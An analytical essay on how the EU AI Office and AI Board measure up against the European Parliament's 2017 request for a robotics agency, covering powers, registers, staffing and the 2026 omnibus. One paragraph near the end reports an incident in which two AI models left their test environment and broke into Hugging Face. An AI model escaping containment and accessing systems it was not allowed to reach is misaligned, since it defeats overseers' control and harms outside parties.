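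The talks took place behind closed doors, so the outcome is clearer than the reasons for it. The deciding factor was probably general-purpose models. Once both sides wanted binding rules for the companies that make these models, and wanted the EU to enforce them centrally, an EU body needed the power to demand documents and impose fines. The Commission already did this in competition cases and had just begun to supervise the largest online platforms. It could take such decisions without any argument over how much power the *Meroni* case law lets an agency have, and it could start hiring at once. A new agency would have needed a budget and a director, and setting it up would probably have taken a couple of years.

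Parliament therefore gave up the independence and got more enforcement than it had asked for. This may well have been a good trade for anyone who mainly wanted the AI companies supervised, but it was a worse one for anyone who wanted advice from people who do not work for the Commission, which was the stronger argument for an agency.

Parliament did save one clause, which requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and whether the EU should "upgrade" it. The Commission will be judging one of its own departments, and it is free to conclude that no change is needed.

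### Calls in 2025 and 2026

Parliament does not seem to have renewed its request for an agency in 2025 or 2026. It could have done so by amending the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, as it had amended the original AI Act proposal. JURI, where the idea had started, contributed an opinion to Parliament's report on the 2025 proposal.

The word "agency" has returned in academic writing instead. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis (2026) presents an agency as a way to complete the EU's system of AI regulation. The proposal does not bind any institution.

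A letter of June 2026 differed from these calls in that it asked for a standing committee of Parliament on AI and robotics. Its members would amend bills and question commissioners, as JURI's do. Parliament could set it up without a proposal from the Commission or the consent of the Council. The committee might help members monitor the AI Office, but a medical device authority in a small country could not turn to it for advice about an algorithm.

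## Testing the AI Office and AI Board against the 2017 request

The Commission set up the AI Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political deal on the AI Act and before the Act had formally passed. It did not need Parliament's or the Council's consent, because it was only rearranging one of its own departments. The Act then created the AI Board and gave both bodies most of their tasks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July.

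### Who runs the two bodies

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* makes the Office part of DG Connect and subject to that department's annual management plan. Lucilla Sioli, who already led DG Connect's work on AI, became the Office's first head. DG Connect answers to Henna Virkkunen, who voted against the proposed agency's register in 2017.

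Under the Act's definitions, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission, so any fine attributed to the Office is imposed by the Commission. Despite its name, the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, according to a footnote in the Commission's decision. That category includes the EU's Publications Office. In January 2024 the AI Office's autonomy was still under discussion, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, and a leaked draft gave it a separate budget line. The final decision instead pays for it by moving staff and money within DG Connect and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

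The Board is less dependent on the Commission than the version in the 2021 draft. The European Commission's *Article 65* gives each member state one representative, and one of them chairs the meetings. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. The Office attends without a vote, but it is the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda. The Board advises the Commission and the member states, shares expertise among national authorities and can issue opinions on its own initiative.

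Two other groups bring in outsiders. The advisory forum has members from industry, small firms, universities and civil society, and permanent seats for ENISA, the EU's fundamental rights agency and the European standards bodies. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to dangers from general-purpose AI models and help national authorities, sometimes for a fee. The Commission picks the members of both. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* gives June 2026 as the start of their terms, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

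### The nine items

The table below takes "robotics" to include AI in general, which favours the Office.

| 2017 item | Verdict | Provision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Partly met | AI Act, Articles 64, 66, 68 and 69 | The Office, Board and panel serve the Commission and national authorities, but Parliament and the Council have no right to their advice |
| Monitoring | Met | 2024 decision, Article 2 | The Office follows AI markets and technologies |
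| Standards | Met | 2024 decision, Article 3 | It helps to develop best practices and evaluate existing standards |
| Rules and principles | Met | 2024 decision, Article 3; AI Act, Articles 56 and 66 | It helps to prepare rules, guidelines and codes of practice, and the Board gives opinions |
| Consumer protection | Met | AI Act, Articles 50, 55 and 75 | It enforces some rules on chatbots and deepfakes, and oversees large-scale risks from the most advanced models |
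| A yearly report | Partly met | AI Act, Article 112 | The Commission tells Parliament every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, but does not have to survey the technology |
| A register | Partly met | AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 | The Act provides for a database, which leaves out most robots |
| A budget | Not met | 2024 decision, Article 8; AI Act, Article 64 | The Office has a legal promise of "adequate resources" but no budget of its own |
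| A mixed staff | Partly met | 2024 decision, Article 8; AI Act, Article 68 | The Office employs technical specialists, but most of the outside experts only advise it |

The verdict on rules and principles is generous, because the Office is part of the Commission, which will decide on its recommendations. Parliament probably wanted a more independent adviser. If "robotics" means machines with bodies, the monitoring request was also partly met at best, since the Commission did not mention robots in its 2024 decision.

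The nine items don't include legal personality or separate management because Parliament took both for granted when it asked for an "agency". The Office has neither, so it could do well on every item in the table and still not be the kind of body Parliament described.

The overlap also doesn't show that the 2017 request led to the Office. In the recitals of its decision, the Commission cites the draft AI Act, its coordinated plan on AI, the EU's digital targets and a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, but not Parliament's resolution. The resolution may still have had an influence, since it was part of the debate that led to the AI Act. But almost any public body for AI would monitor the technology, collect expertise and advise on rules. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does much the same, and its creation isn't attributed to the European Parliament.

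### The register of robots

Parliament wanted a register "for the purposes of traceability", but gave few details. In a separate passage on insurance, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving robots individual registration numbers, so that anyone dealing with a robot could look up its compensation fund and the limits of that fund's liability. The AI Act's database is a different kind of list:

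| Question | Robot register (2017) | AI Act database |
|---|---|---|
| What does it list? | Advanced robots, in categories the Commission would choose | AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing |
| Who registers? | Parliament did not say | The provider, and public authorities that use such a system |
| What do they record? | Possibly a number for each robot, with details of its compensation fund | Trade name, purpose, basic operating logic, countries of sale, certificates, and whether the system is still on the market |
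| Who runs it? | Possibly the agency | The Commission |
| Who can read it? | Anyone dealing with the robot, at least for the insurance details | The public, apart from restricted sections |

The right-hand column comes mostly from the European Commission's *Article 71* and *Annex VIII*. A provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*.

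The database leaves out most robots because of how the Act defines "high-risk". An AI system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The database covers only systems that are high-risk because of their use. It therefore excludes surgical robots that are high-risk only as medical devices, along with factory robot arms, driverless cars and drones. Robot vacuum cleaners are normally not high-risk under either test.

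The database includes a robot if it does one of the listed jobs. A robot that interviews job applicants would be included, as would a laptop program that does the same interviews. A police robot that recognises faces would go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under Article 49, providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, register their systems at national level instead.

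Some of the missing robots appear in other registers. The EU has a database of medical devices, and member states register cars and many drone operators. But the proposal was meant to let people look up all advanced robots in one place, which they still cannot do.

The database also lists products, whereas a car register lists individual cars. If a provider recalls a system, the database should show the recall and the countries where the provider sold the system, but not who owns one. That makes it less useful for tracing a dangerous machine than the numbered register Parliament had suggested.

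The digital omnibus shortened some of the entries. A provider that considers its system harmless despite a listed use must still register it, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it is sold. The omnibus also postponed the rules that define high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, so providers must enter little before then.

### Powers that Parliament did not ask for

The Office has much stronger powers than the 2017 agency would have had. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, meant to be used from least to most severe. The Office can first demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to fix a problem or, in a serious case, withdraw the model from the EU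 market.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The digital omnibus extended the Office's remit from models to many of the products built on them. Under the new Article 75, the Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. It also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter and seal business premises, question staff, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies.

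The member states wanted to limit the Commission's discretion. During the talks, a compromise text from the Council's Cypriot presidency restricted the Office's powers, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Under the final law, the Office must inform a country's national authority before inspecting a company there or removing a product from that country's market. National authorities can also ask the Office to investigate a suspected violation, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act.

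The Office's exclusive remit over AI systems does not cover regulated products such as machinery, medical devices and toys, even when the same company makes the product and the model that controls it. If a company sells a humanoid robot that runs on its own general-purpose model, the Office supervises the model, but national authorities generally supervise the robot under product safety law.

The omnibus moved machinery, which includes most industrial robots, further from the Office's remit. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The stated reason is that the two laws overlap, which is sensible enough for manufacturers. But Parliament wanted a single body with expertise on robots in every sector in 2017, and in 2026 it agreed to put the largest group of robots back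 under sector rules.

### Staff and money

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The whole Office is larger than the headline suggests. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 people there, including lawyers, economists and staff who promote the use of AI, but it had planned for about 140.

For comparison, ENISA had a little over 100 staff and a budget of roughly €25 million a year in the mid-2020s. The Office is therefore already about as large as a small agency, and its lack of independence has little to do with its size.

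The difference in funding is more important. ENISA has its own budget and publishes accounts. The Office draws on the AI part of Digital Europe, which also pays for AI projects, so an outsider can't easily tell what supervision costs. The omnibus added a clause that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but made it subject to the normal budget procedure. Parliament can quote the clause in budget talks, but the clause doesn't guarantee the Office any extra posts.

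### Inside the Commission or outside it

The new powers strengthen the case for keeping the Office inside the Commission. The Commission already supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. When one of them builds a chatbot into its search engine, the same officials can examine both sets of risks, or at least consult colleagues in the same building. A separate agency would need an agreement to share evidence with the Commission, and companies could also dispute in court which body had authority over them.

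However, the Office has two jobs that can conflict. In its decision, the European Commission told it both to investigate AI companies and to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help make the EU more competitive. An official who thinks a popular model should come off the market has to convince superiors whose department is also trying to get European firms to use more AI. Fines on American companies can also become a trade issue, and the Commission handles trade policy too.

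A separate agency would also be subject to politics. Member states sit on agency boards, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT, out of concern for their own AI companies. The Commission is probably the better choice for enforcement, provided that it publishes its decisions and courts can review them, as the omnibus requires for AI systems. Independence matters more for advice. Giving Parliament and the Council the right to put questions directly to the scientific panel would help with that, and it would be a smaller change than creating an agency.

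### Since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Office opened a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The scientific panel had just held its first meeting.

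These are preparations for enforcement, and the powers in the Act don't count as work already done. A fine by the end of 2026 would be very quick. DG Connect opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023, and the first fine in that case came two years later.

An incident in July showed how much the Office depends on what companies tell it. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Providers of the most advanced models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. If Benifei was right, either this duty did not cover the incident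 or the report came too late. The Office can demand documents, but that power is of little use if it doesn't know what to ask for.

National enforcement is further behind. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a "hybrid enforcement model" shared between the Commission and the member states. Countries had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had reportedly done so. National authorities will handle most robots, and many of these authorities will need the outside expertise that Parliament wanted an agency to provide.

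The AI Act still leaves open whether the EU should create an agency. Besides the 2028 review of the Office's powers and resources, Article 112 requires the European Commission to publish a report by August 2029 that assesses the possible need for a "Union agency". By August 2031 the Commission must also assess how enforcement has worked and, where appropriate, propose changes that address the need for an agency.

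The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, the day the review of the Office is due, but did not change the review dates. The 2028 review will therefore cover no experience with those rules, and the 2029 report will cover at most a year. The 2031 assessment will be the first that can use a few years of evidence on whether national authorities can cope with AI in medical devices and other regulated products.
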